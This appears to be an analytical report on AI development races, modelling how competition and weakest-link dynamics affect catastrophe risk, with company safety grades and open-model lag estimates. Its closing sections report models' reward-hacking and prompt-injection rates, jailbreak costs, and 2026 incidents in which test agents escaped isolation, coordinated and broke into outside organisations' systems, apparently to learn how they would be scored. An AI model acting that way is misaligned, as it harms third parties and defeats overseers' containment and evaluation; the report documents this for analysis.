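| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |

Less enmity and a greater role for capability both reduce the risk. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. With µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent, because only weak teams take risks in that setting and a weak team rarely wins against four others. Armstrong and colleagues still consider merging teams the more useful policy in general.

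"Racing to the Precipice" finds, surprisingly, that the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, as does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the enmity between them and on µ, the importance of capability relative to safety in winning the race.

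Luck changes how the dangers of private and public knowledge compare. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a similar race between two states, in which a higher score makes victory more likely but not certain. The decisiveness of the race, m, sets how much more likely. Armstrong's model is the extreme case, where the higher score always wins. With high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in very decisive races but safer in less decisive ones, because a leader with a close rival no longer gains much from a small cut in safety. In one set of simulations, the order reversed at m = 6. Total ignorance remained at least as safe as private knowledge, but developers that test and publish the abilities of every new model can hardly return to it.

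Secrecy may also do harm that a model with a single round of choices leaves out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In this model, hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace.

### How racing lowers the average

In Armstrong's equilibrium, the weighted average of safety falls because the teams likely to win cut their own safety for fear of losing. No team wins by being more reckless than the others. With no information, all teams are equally cautious, and in the other two settings the most capable team always wins. In the model, every team can also achieve total safety if it chooses to, so disasters happen only because teams are unwilling to be safe. If alignment is hard, some teams may also be unable to, which adds to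 the risk.

Reckless teams can win when developers differ in how much they fear a disaster, a difference that Armstrong's model excludes. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those willing to abandon safety may arrive first. The formula that Emery-Xu and colleagues use for luck gives an idea of the size of this effect. A team whose score is higher by g wins with probability

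1 / (1 + e^(−m·g))

Suppose two teams are equally capable, but one chooses a safety level of 0.9 and the other 0.3. Their simple average is 0.6. At m = 1, the less careful team wins 65 per cent of the time and the world's expected safety is 0.51. At m = 5, it wins 95 per cent of the time and expected safety falls to 0.33. But if the careful team's capability is higher by 1, that team wins 88 per cent of the time at m = 5, and expected safety rises to 0.83. When the first to finish decides the outcome, the world is therefore much safer if the careful developer's lead in capability is large enough to make up for the speed it loses to caution.

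Some experimental evidence suggests that people cut corners to catch up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last choice and to their own position, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of this type of game. Two companies repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development, and the unsafe choice always earns more in the current round. The company that has made more progress at the end wins a prize of 100, but only that company risks a setback, and each unsafe choice it made increases the risk.

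As in Armstrong's model, the loser's recklessness does no harm. But the setback affects only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everyone. Real developers may therefore be more careful than these players, who can gamble when they are behind without endangering anyone else. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where states share the risk, a laggard that is not very capable does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

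### Does the first success end the race?

The first-finisher rule assumes that the first project to finish ends all the others. A disaster would end them because nobody would be left to continue, but a safe AI would end them only if its developer used it to stop the other developers or if they gave up.

Let z be the probability that a safe winner stops the others or makes their AI harmless. If it doesn't, suppose that everyone else eventually finishes and that one failure is fatal. The world's chance of safety is then

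z × (w₁q₁ + … + wₙqₙ) + (1 − z) × (q₁ × … × qₙ)

which is a mixture of the first-finisher and weakest-link results. For A, B and C, it is 0.78 when z = 1, 0.48 when z = 0.5 and 0.19 when z = 0. The best place for help changes as well. An extra point of q does most good at A, the likeliest winner, if z is above about 0.46, and at C, the least competent, if z is below that. (If the world could survive an unsafe first AI, a later safe one might still rescue it, and the result would move towards the best-shot rule.)

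Several near-equal developers make a high z less plausible. Suppose the winner needs four months to stop the others, who are two, three, five and nine months behind. The winner and two others will finish before it can act, and all three have to be safe. If each has an independent 90 per cent chance of being safe, the chance that the world is safe is 73 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if the winner could act at once and 59 per cent if it needed ten months. In this case, a weakest-link rule applies to every developer that finishes before the winner can act.

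*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) gives further reasons to doubt that the winner takes all, including espionage and independent discovery. Two past races support this doubt, because the first success did not stop the rival. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States launched its own satellite in January 1958. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in 1953. Advanced AI could be different, because it might give its owner new ways to stop a competitor, but the owner would have to be willing to use them within a few months.

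If the losers' AI also affects the outcome, developers may take even less care than in Armstrong's race. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested this by letting overall safety depend on both states, with a weight of γ on the winner's precautions and 1 − γ on the loser's. As the weights become more equal, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution but still gives up as much speed. When the states have no information, enmity is at its maximum, µ = 1 and the higher score always wins, each state chooses a safety level of 0.5 if only the winner's precautions count. If both states' precautions count equally, each chooses 0.25, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

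## How much care do developers take under each rule?

The calculations so far mostly treated each developer's competence as fixed. But competence includes willingness, and how much care a company takes depends partly on what the others do. A company can save its money if a rival's work already protects everyone, and extra care may seem pointless if a careless rival already endangers everyone. The aggregation rule therefore affects safety both by combining the developers' efforts and by changing how much effort each makes.

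### When care only costs money

Varian works out the choices of two people who maintain the same system. In an AI version, developer i values safety at vᵢ, pays cᵢ for each unit of effort and chooses its effort xᵢ to make

vᵢ·P(X) − cᵢxᵢ

as large as possible. P is the probability that the world is safe, and X is the sum, minimum or maximum of the two efforts. (With a fixed number of developers, the sum can stand in for the average.) Each extra unit of X raises P by less than the one before. A developer acting alone would therefore add effort until one more unit brought it only as much benefit as it cost. The higher its benefit-cost ratio, v/c, the more effort it would make.

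Varian does not specify a formula for P. If P(X) = 1 − e^(−X), a developer acting alone stops adding effort when the probability of safety reaches 1 − c/v. If c = 1 and each acts alone, an eager developer with v = 10 would make 2.3 units of effort, giving a 90 per cent probability of safety, and a reluctant one with v = 4 would make 1.4 units, giving 75 per cent.

If efforts add up, the eager developer makes all the effort and the reluctant one free rides. At 90 per cent safety, a little more effort is worth only 0.4 per unit to the reluctant developer but costs 1 per unit. The roles can't be reversed, because if the reluctant developer made the effort, the eager one would top up the total to 2.3 units, and the reluctant one would then cut back.

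Varian reaches the same result for the best-shot rule, under which only the developer with the highest benefit-cost ratio makes any effort. With these numbers, however, there is also an equilibrium in which safety depends entirely on the reluctant developer, which makes 1.4 units of effort while the eager one makes none. Because only the largest effort counts, the eager developer would have to make all 2.3 units itself to raise safety from 75 to 90 per cent. That effort would cost it 2.3, but the extra safety would be worth only 1.5 to it.

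Under the weakest-link rule, nobody can free ride, because a developer that cuts its effort below the other's makes itself less safe. A developer also gains nothing by exceeding the other's effort, so each matches the other, up to the effort it would make alone. Any shared level between 0 and 1.4 units is an equilibrium, and the developer with the lower benefit-cost ratio sets the upper limit.

The last column of the table shows the safety that the two would choose if they wanted the greatest joint benefit after costs.

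| Rule | Who works | Safety in equilibrium | Best for both jointly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | The eager developer | 90% | 93% |
| Best-shot | The eager developer, or only the reluctant one | 90% or 75% | 93% |
| Weakest-link | Both, equally | Anything from 0 to 75% | 86% |

Varian, like Hirshleifer, expects developers under the weakest-link rule to settle on the best of their many equilibria, since every developer prefers it. If they move in turn and see each other's choices, that equilibrium is the only one left. When efforts add up, taking turns can reduce safety. If the eager developer goes first, it can make no effort and leave the reluctant one to make 1.4 units. Safety then falls from 90 to 75 per cent, but the eager developer saves enough effort to be better off overall.

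Varian's result that more people make a weakest-link system less reliable assumes that their costs differ. If developers are identical, their number doesn't affect safety. For example, if each has a benefit-cost ratio of 10, safety is 90 per cent with two developers or with fifty, whether efforts add up or the smallest one counts (assuming that they reach the best equilibrium). Under the weakest-link rule, 90 per cent is also the ideal. When efforts add up, the ideal rises to 98 per cent for five developers, because more of them benefit from the same work, so the shortfall from free riding increases as the group grows. In this model, adding developers reduces safety under the weakest-link rule only if a newcomer has a lower benefit-cost ratio than every existing developer.

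### When carelessness helps a company win

In Varian's model, developers' only reason to choose less safety is that it costs less. Real companies also compete, and *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) adds a prize for which N developers compete. Each chooses how loosely to restrict its AI, for instance how much the AI may do on its own. Looser limits make a stronger product, but beyond some unknown level, the same for everyone, they cause a catastrophe. The loosest limits anyone chooses therefore determine the risk, which is a weakest-link rule for restraint.

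Every developer's payoff is −1 if there is a catastrophe. Otherwise, a developer gets π if it wins the prize and 0 if it loses. Polborn illustrates the trade-off with Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project. When Compton first heard that a bomb might make the oceans explode, he thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to run that risk at all, which corresponds to π = 0. He later agreed to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million.

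If developer i's limits have looseness xᵢ, it wins with probability

xᵢ^α / (x₁^α + x₂^α + … + x_N^α)

where α measures how decisive a stronger product is. Against one rival, limits that are 10 per cent looser give a developer a 57 per cent chance of winning when α = 3 and a 95 per cent chance when α = 30.

A developer with tighter limits than another developer's can loosen them to that level without adding risk, and doing so improves its chance of winning. In equilibrium, all developers therefore choose the same level, even if some fear a catastrophe much more than others. The developer with the highest π has the most to gain from loosening its limits further, so its preferences alone determine which levels can be equilibria.

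Polborn works through a case in which the risk of catastrophe, p, rises in proportion to x. Suppose that all N developers share the same level and one of them loosens its limits by 1 per cent. The risk rises by 0.01p, and a catastrophe would cost the developer its survival and its 1/N chance of the prize, 1 + π/N in total. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01·α(N − 1)/N², which is worth something only if there is no catastrophe. Setting the cost equal to the gain gives the lowest risk at which nobody wants to go further:

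p / (1 − p) = απ(N − 1) / (N(N + π))

The table gives this risk when winning is worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost (π = 0.1).

| Developers | α = 3 | α = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A single developer would take no risk, since it has nobody to beat. Two developers in a very decisive contest accept a 42 per cent chance of catastrophe for a prize worth a tenth of the loss. Each developer's expected payoff is then −0.39, whereas very tight limits on both would give each about 0.05. The 42 per cent outcome is the best equilibrium for the two developers. Any looser limits they share, or no limits at all, would also be an equilibrium, because neither gains by being the only one to hold back.

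One eager developer is enough to raise the risk substantially. If two developers both have a π of 0.01, the risk is 0.7 per cent at α = 3. If one of them has a π of 0.1 instead, the risk rises to 6.7 per cent, and the cautious developer loosens its limits as much as the eager one does.

### Do more rivals make the world safer?

In Polborn's model, a contest between two developers is the worst case, as long as no developer values the prize more than survival. At α = 3, a developer with one rival raises its chance of winning by 0.75 percentage points if it loosens the limits by 1 per cent. With four rivals, the gain is only 0.48 points, while the developer still loses nearly as much in a catastrophe.

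This differs from the earlier result, that every extra developer adds danger to a weakest-link world, because the two rest on different assumptions. The earlier one held each developer's competence fixed and let the developers fail independently. In Polborn's model, all developers have the same limits and face the same unknown danger level, so five are no more likely than two to cross it. The comparison also keeps the highest π the same, so no newcomer is more reckless than the most reckless developer already there.

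Both assumptions matter. At α = 3, five developers are safer than two only if the most eager of the five has a π below about 0.15. If its π is 0.2, the risk is 8.5 per cent, compared with 6.7 per cent for two developers with a π of 0.1. Independent failures would make a bigger difference. If the figures of 6.7 and 4.5 per cent applied to each developer separately and no developer changed its behaviour, the world's risk would be 13 per cent with two developers and 21 per cent with five, even though each of the five was more careful.

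*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models a probabilistic form of the weakest-link rule. Any laboratory can separately cause a catastrophe that ruins them all, and the laboratories' risks add up. Each laboratory chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable, and the sooner it finishes, the better its chance of a commercial prize. With two laboratories in the model, each spends 11 per cent and the risk of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three, each spends 50 per cent and the risk is 75 per cent. With four or five, each spends 95 per cent and the risk is 81 per cent.

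More rivals thus make each laboratory less careful, the reverse of Polborn's result. The main version of the model divides a given total danger among the laboratories, so as their number grows, each accounts for a smaller part and adds less to the risk of its own ruin by speeding up. If each laboratory instead carries a fixed danger of its own, laboratories may slow down as more join, but total risk still rises in the calculations for one to five laboratories. In Polborn's model, by contrast, a developer that goes beyond the others' level raises the risk by the full amount.

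These percentages describe an invented scenario. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the model's prize is just large enough to make three laboratories put half their computing power into capability. The directions of the effects are more informative than their sizes. Competition, for example, can undo part of a gain in safety competence. If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the laboratories kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But they respond by racing faster, so it falls only to 66 per cent.

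### Slowing down together

Developers can also watch and respond to one another, which models with a single round of choices leave out. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Above it, the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits depends on how far the more capable firm is above the threshold.

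This too is a weakest-link rule for restraint, because the firm that has gone furthest determines the risk and the other can't lower it by holding back. Competence plays no part, because the same safety threshold applies to both firms.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β. If both firms slow from racing to the speed of the threshold, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β), because a slower rival also does it less harm. A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α. What happens depends on how these two costs compare with the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh summarise as a single rate of disaster:

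- If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no equilibrium of the basic model has them keep pace with the threshold forever.
- If the danger is between the two costs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If the danger is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing isn't.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two costs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a danger of 0.9. Two firms level with the threshold would each get a payoff of 0.40 from pacing together and 0.345 from racing, so both prefer a shared slowdown. But a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 if it slows down and its rival never does, which is slightly less than it would get by racing, so neither firm has a reason to slow down alone.

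In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while a leader that isn't too far above the threshold slows down or stops. Once the firms are level, they advance at the same speed as the threshold. Faster progress in safety and more patience about profits make this equilibrium easier to sustain.

Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm whose new models become visible only after a delay can build up a lead before its rival responds. When the danger is in the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as staff of the testing organisation METR, could shorten the delay.

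### What people do in the laboratory

Where several equilibria exist, the mathematics doesn't determine which one people will reach, but experiments give some idea. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987) had people contribute under all three rules. When players moved in turn, the results strongly confirmed the theory, which predicts the least free riding under the weakest-link rule and the most under the best-shot rule. When players made sealed bids, without seeing what others were doing, they got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

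Group size also affects how well players coordinate. In the classic study, *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), players repeatedly faced a weakest-link choice without being able to talk. *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (Carlsson, Ek and Lange, 2024) cites it among the experiments in which larger groups typically coordinate less well than small ones, or at best equally well. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) attributes the players' behaviour to strategic uncertainty, meaning doubt about what the others will do.

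Such doubt grows with the size of the group. Suppose that a high effort succeeds only if everyone else makes one too, and that each of the others has a 95 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all of them do is 95 per cent in a pair, 63 per cent in a group of ten and 46 per cent in a group of sixteen. If the benefit of success is twice the burden of the effort, a high effort makes sense in the pair and in the group of ten but not in the group of sixteen, where cooperation can fail even if nobody is selfish.

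The experiment by Carlsson and colleagues comes closest to the problem of AI safety, because its players may not know how much effort is enough. The experiment put 580 students in Vienna into groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens and could give any number of them to a common pool. The first ten tokens cost the giver €0.10 each and the rest €0.50 each, and every token in the pool paid €0.05 to each member. If the pool fell short of the group's threshold, every member lost €15.

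In the weakest-link groups, every member had to give at least the threshold amount. Some groups knew it was 15 tokens, while others knew only that it lay somewhere from 10 to 20, with every number equally likely. In the other groups, only the total counted, and the threshold was 150 or somewhere from 100 to 200. Each student decided once without communicating. They then joined new groups, where everyone announced a non-binding pledge and proposed a total for the group before deciding again. They learned no results until the end. The table gives the average chance of reaching the threshold.

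| Rule and threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weakest-link, known | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest-link, uncertain | 2% | 15% |
| Sum, known | 30% | 60% |
| Sum, uncertain | 37% | 50% |

The weakest-link groups did better than the groups whose contributions added up when the students knew the threshold and could make pledges, but worse when the threshold was uncertain. Even a narrow threshold range of 14 to 16 tokens cut the success rate of weakest-link groups with pledges from 90 to 46 per cent. Simple equilibrium theory doesn't predict this reversal. With the wide range, it allows the weakest-link groups to cooperate at any level from 10 to 20 tokens, while in the sum groups the only equilibrium in which everyone gives the same amount is the one in which they all give nothing.

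A few people caused most of the failures. Average contributions hardly changed when the weakest-link threshold became uncertain, but 5 per cent of the students now gave nothing. At that rate, a random group of ten has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and 40 per cent of the groups could not succeed because someone gave fewer than 10 tokens. When contributions were summed, other members could make up for a low one.

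This is discouraging for a weakest-link world in which nobody knows how difficult alignment is. The result for known thresholds is more hopeful because it suggests that a clear requirement may help developers coordinate even before anyone enforces it. But a published standard clarifies only what developers have agreed to do. They can all meet it and still fail if it is below the true difficulty.

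The evidence on pledges is mixed. In the weakest-link groups with a known threshold, 77 per cent of students gave exactly what they had pledged. Carlsson and colleagues modelled the sum groups on earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, in which people facing an uncertain threshold pledged about as much but gave only around half of it. Those players had five practice rounds, in which they may have learned that pledges were unreliable.

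Students playing for a few euros can't show how likely an AI company is to cut corners. A company has a board, lawyers, investors and employees who can resign. It deals with the same rivals for years and knows far more about them than a student knows about nine strangers. These differences might make coordination easier. But the students gained nothing from doing better than the rest of their group, and they all had the same number of tokens and the same stake. Companies compete for customers and differ in how much they fear a catastrophe, and in Polborn's model both make restraint harder.

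The experiments show that a weakest-link group can fail even when nearly everyone in it contributes, and that uncertainty about the threshold can be enough to cause this. It would be a mistake to apply the 15 or 90 per cent figures to AI.

### A pause that depends on being ahead

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is a real case of restraint that depends on rivals. In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its AI reached a new level of danger before adequate safeguards were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, replaced that promise and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

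The main justification, according to the Centre for the Governance of AI's analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, was a collective action problem. The risk of catastrophe depends on all the leading developers, and if Anthropic slowed down while others didn't, less responsible companies could take the lead. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". A company that only wanted to earn more could give the same reasons, so they don't establish Anthropic's motives.

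The reasoning closely follows Polborn's model, in which a developer that sets tighter limits than its loosest rival loses its chance of winning without improving safety. It also resembles the pacing equilibrium of Fudenberg and Koh, in which a leader slows down and a follower races.

The case against pausing alone is weaker if developers can fail separately, because a company that pauses then at least removes the danger from its own next system. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, if one of three laboratories slows to the pace that would be best for all three jointly, the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, even though its rivals slow down only partly. If all three slow to that pace, the risk falls to 6 per cent, so one company's restraint achieves about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule would. However, the model leaves out differences in competence, and Anthropic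 worried that a less responsible company would take its place.

A promise to pause when well ahead also fails to cover a close race. At most one company can have a significant lead over all the others, so if several were level at the front, no developer would have to pause, even if all had made the promise. Level firms can still pace together in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A promise to slow down if the others do would cover this case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved towards such a promise in September 2026 when he called for "pacing the frontier", and the heads of several rival companies supported him.

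Such a promise works only if rivals expect the company to keep it and can see whether it does. Anthropic's original commitment to pause lasted two years and five months.

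## How far apart are developers, and whose systems have failed?

Other developers besides Anthropic have retreated from promises to pause. By mid-2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped theirs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on safety, and these three and Anthropic have the best grades.

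The competence scores in the earlier examples were invented. The index is one of the few attempts to give real companies something similar.

### Grades for nine companies

For the summer 2026 edition, the institute collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, test results, press reports and a survey that five of the nine companies answered. It sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies against an absolute standard, each in the areas they knew best, and decided how much each indicator should count. A company's overall score is the average of its six area scores, on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+).

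The last column of the table gives each company's grade for "existential safety", the area most relevant to catastrophe. This area covers the company's plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Score | Grade | Winter 2025 grade | Existential safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ |
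| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | none | F |

The best score is eight times the worst, but it is only a C+. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure linking dangerous test results to decisions about releasing a model. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no full safety framework. Among the leaders, OpenAI's management can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release that executives wanted.

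Four grades have fallen since the winter edition and one has risen. Some of these changes mean little, because OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, the institute had added two indicators (on serious incidents and military use), and the panel had a new member. The falls at xAI and DeepSeek are harder to dismiss. A D starts at 1.0, so xAI must have lost at least 0.35 points and DeepSeek at least 0.53.

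On existential safety, the gap has grown because the leaders have improved. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces the grades from summer 2025, when Anthropic had a D, Google DeepMind a D- and OpenAI an F. All three have since improved a little, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai still have the F they had then. Under a weakest-link rule, the leaders' progress that year made no difference if any of those four had dangerous AI.

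### What a grade measures

These grades mostly reflect what companies have documented publicly. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of them is whether the company answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The four companies that didn't answer it hold the last four places. Perhaps secretive companies are also careless, or perhaps they lose marks for being secretive. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice. It also has to assume official reports are truthful, and it can't assess how well a company protects its models from theft.

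Chinese companies may look worse than they are in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). The index cautioned that it scored self-governance and openness, which are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. It also noted that China already regulated advanced AI, so its companies relied less on their own rules. For the 2026 edition, the institute gave the panel a guide to Chinese regulation to reduce this bias.

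Mistral objected that the framework doesn't suit the way it develops AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify, so it has less control over how people use them than a company that keeps its models on its own computers. The comparison may therefore be unfair to Mistral as a business, but that is no reason to think the world is safer than the grade suggests, because a lack of control is dangerous whatever the developer's reasons for it.

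A second rating looks only at the companies' published safety frameworks. Stelling (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, calculated that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use at a peer would score 51 per cent. That is almost three times the median, which implies a median of about 18 per cent. Companies could therefore improve a great deal by copying one another, but even their best current practices combined would earn only about half marks. The rating isn't a fully independent check on the index, because it comes from the non-profit SaferAI, whose indicators and evidence the Future of Life Institute uses in one of the index's six areas.

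### Testing the models themselves

Tests of behaviour avoid some of these problems, because a company can't improve its result by publishing a policy. In July 2026, FAR AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the amounts differed more than a hundredfold. Later that year, the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker of 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the tracker's results, including rates of reward hacking.

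| Developer | Index grade | Cost of breaking safeguards | Reward hacking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ | over $14,000 | 4.1% |
| OpenAI | C | over $14,000 | 0.8% |
| Google DeepMind | C | under $300 | 62.8% |
| xAI | F | under $300 | 50.9% |

Although Google DeepMind's grade is close to OpenAI's, its models did about as badly as xAI's in both tests. But Google came first on another of Gray Swan's measures. Its Gemini 4 Argon followed malicious instructions hidden in the material it was processing 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for an open model from Nvidia. The reward-hacking figure is for a lighter Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

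A single competence score for each developer hides differences between its models. If any of a company's models are capable enough to start a catastrophe, the company is only as safe as the least safe of those models, so a weakest-link rule can apply within a company as well as between companies.

FAR AI uses the spread between developers to support Gleave's point that criminals can pick the weakest model. This is a good argument about misuse, but it doesn't directly apply to an AI that goes wrong on its own, because nobody picks which developer's system will fail.

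The more encouraging finding is that every weakness FAR AI found belongs to a known type with a known defence, and that other developers already run the defences it recommends. For this kind of safeguard, then, the laggards are short of application, not of discoveries. (The test covered only four models and assumed an attacker with little expertise, so the strong results are not a guarantee.)

### How soon do others catch up?

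A company's grade counts only if its AI is above the dangerous-capability threshold. The next table shows how the lowest, mean and highest index scores change as more companies cross that threshold. The order in which they cross is only an example, and nobody knows how these scores relate to alignment difficulty.

| Companies above the threshold | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
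| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.32 | 2.66 |
| The same and Meta | 1.32 | 2.07 | 2.66 |
| The same, Meta and xAI | 0.65 | 1.78 | 2.66 |
| All nine | 0.33 | 1.27 | 2.66 |

Going from three companies to five cuts the lowest score by two thirds and the mean by less than a quarter. Under a weakest-link rule, safety therefore depends heavily on how long only the leaders have the dangerous capabilities.

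Most estimates of this lag compare the best closed models with the best open-weight ones, whose numerical parameters anyone can download. Mistral and the three Chinese companies in the index all release open models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. In May 2026 it estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points.

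Individual models can differ a good deal from the average gap between open and closed models. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out on 20 April 2026 and scored 151.6 in Epoch's data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level on 18 November 2025, so Kimi was at least five months behind. But Epoch's margin of error for Kimi runs from 148 to 159, which is wider than the average gap. Kimi was the highest-scoring open model in Epoch's data, yet the Future of Life Institute doesn't grade Moonshot, so the developer weakest on safety may be one that nobody has rated.

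Other measures mostly give longer lags. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 that two Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for cyber capabilities, based on Z.ai's GLM-5.3. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and argues that the real gap is almost twice what the public tests show. If that applied to Epoch's general index, a four-month gap would become nearly eight. The post adds that the private tests may overstate the gap, because outside companies often host the open models for these tests and may run them less well.

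A developer may need more time to catch up with the leaders than its current lag suggests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60, and Z.ai may take longer than 3.4 months to match that score. Comparisons of released models can also miss models that a company has finished but not widely released. When Anthropic finished Mythos, it gave the model to only a handful of organisations at first, NDTV reports.

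Developers of closed models are closer together. In Epoch AI's data, the best models that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta released in April and May 2026 are within about 4 points of one another, or about two months of progress at the rate Epoch's figures imply (8 points in four months). Meta's safety score, however, is half of Anthropic's.

Most of this evidence suggests a gap of two to eight months. That is far less than the two years in which Yudkowsky expected five more actors to become able to destroy the world, although he was talking about a much higher level of capability. The guardian in the earlier example, which needed six months to prepare its defences, would be ready in time if its rival were seven months behind, but not if the gap were two months.

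Once a developer publishes an open model, anyone can retrain it, and retraining can disable its safety features. Safety then depends partly on the competence of whoever downloads it. Such a model can be dangerous even if it is half a year behind. According to Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Such attacks are far less serious than a global catastrophe, but the model's developer has an F for existential safety.

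### Models that entered other organisations' systems

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that their models had got into outside organisations' computer systems during tests.

OpenAI's case is the best documented. In mid-July, AI agents in one of its cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to understand how the test would score them.

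Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. It disclosed a fourth case in September. Meta's and Google's cases both involved Irregular, a company that tests AI models for developers.

Whoever set up the tests is partly responsible, since a properly sealed test gives a model no way to reach outside systems. The developers are also responsible for models that used the opening to break in. The two faults need different remedies, because better isolation would have prevented the break-ins but wouldn't change what the same models do after release, when they routinely have internet access.

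The facts also took time to come out. Anthropic's disclosure came more than two months after the first of its tests, and Hugging Face told the public about the July attack before OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. These delays matter because any plan to contain a rogue system depends on somebody noticing it.

All four developers have highly capable AI, as expected, because a weak model can't break into a well-run company. They also have the four highest safety grades. If incidents were unrelated to a company's rank in the index, the chance that the four affected companies would be the top four of nine would be 1 in 126. But a company that tests its models more has more opportunities for a test to go wrong, and a company that discloses more gets both a better grade and a longer list of known incidents, so the pattern doesn't show that good grades are worthless or that safety work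 causes break-ins.

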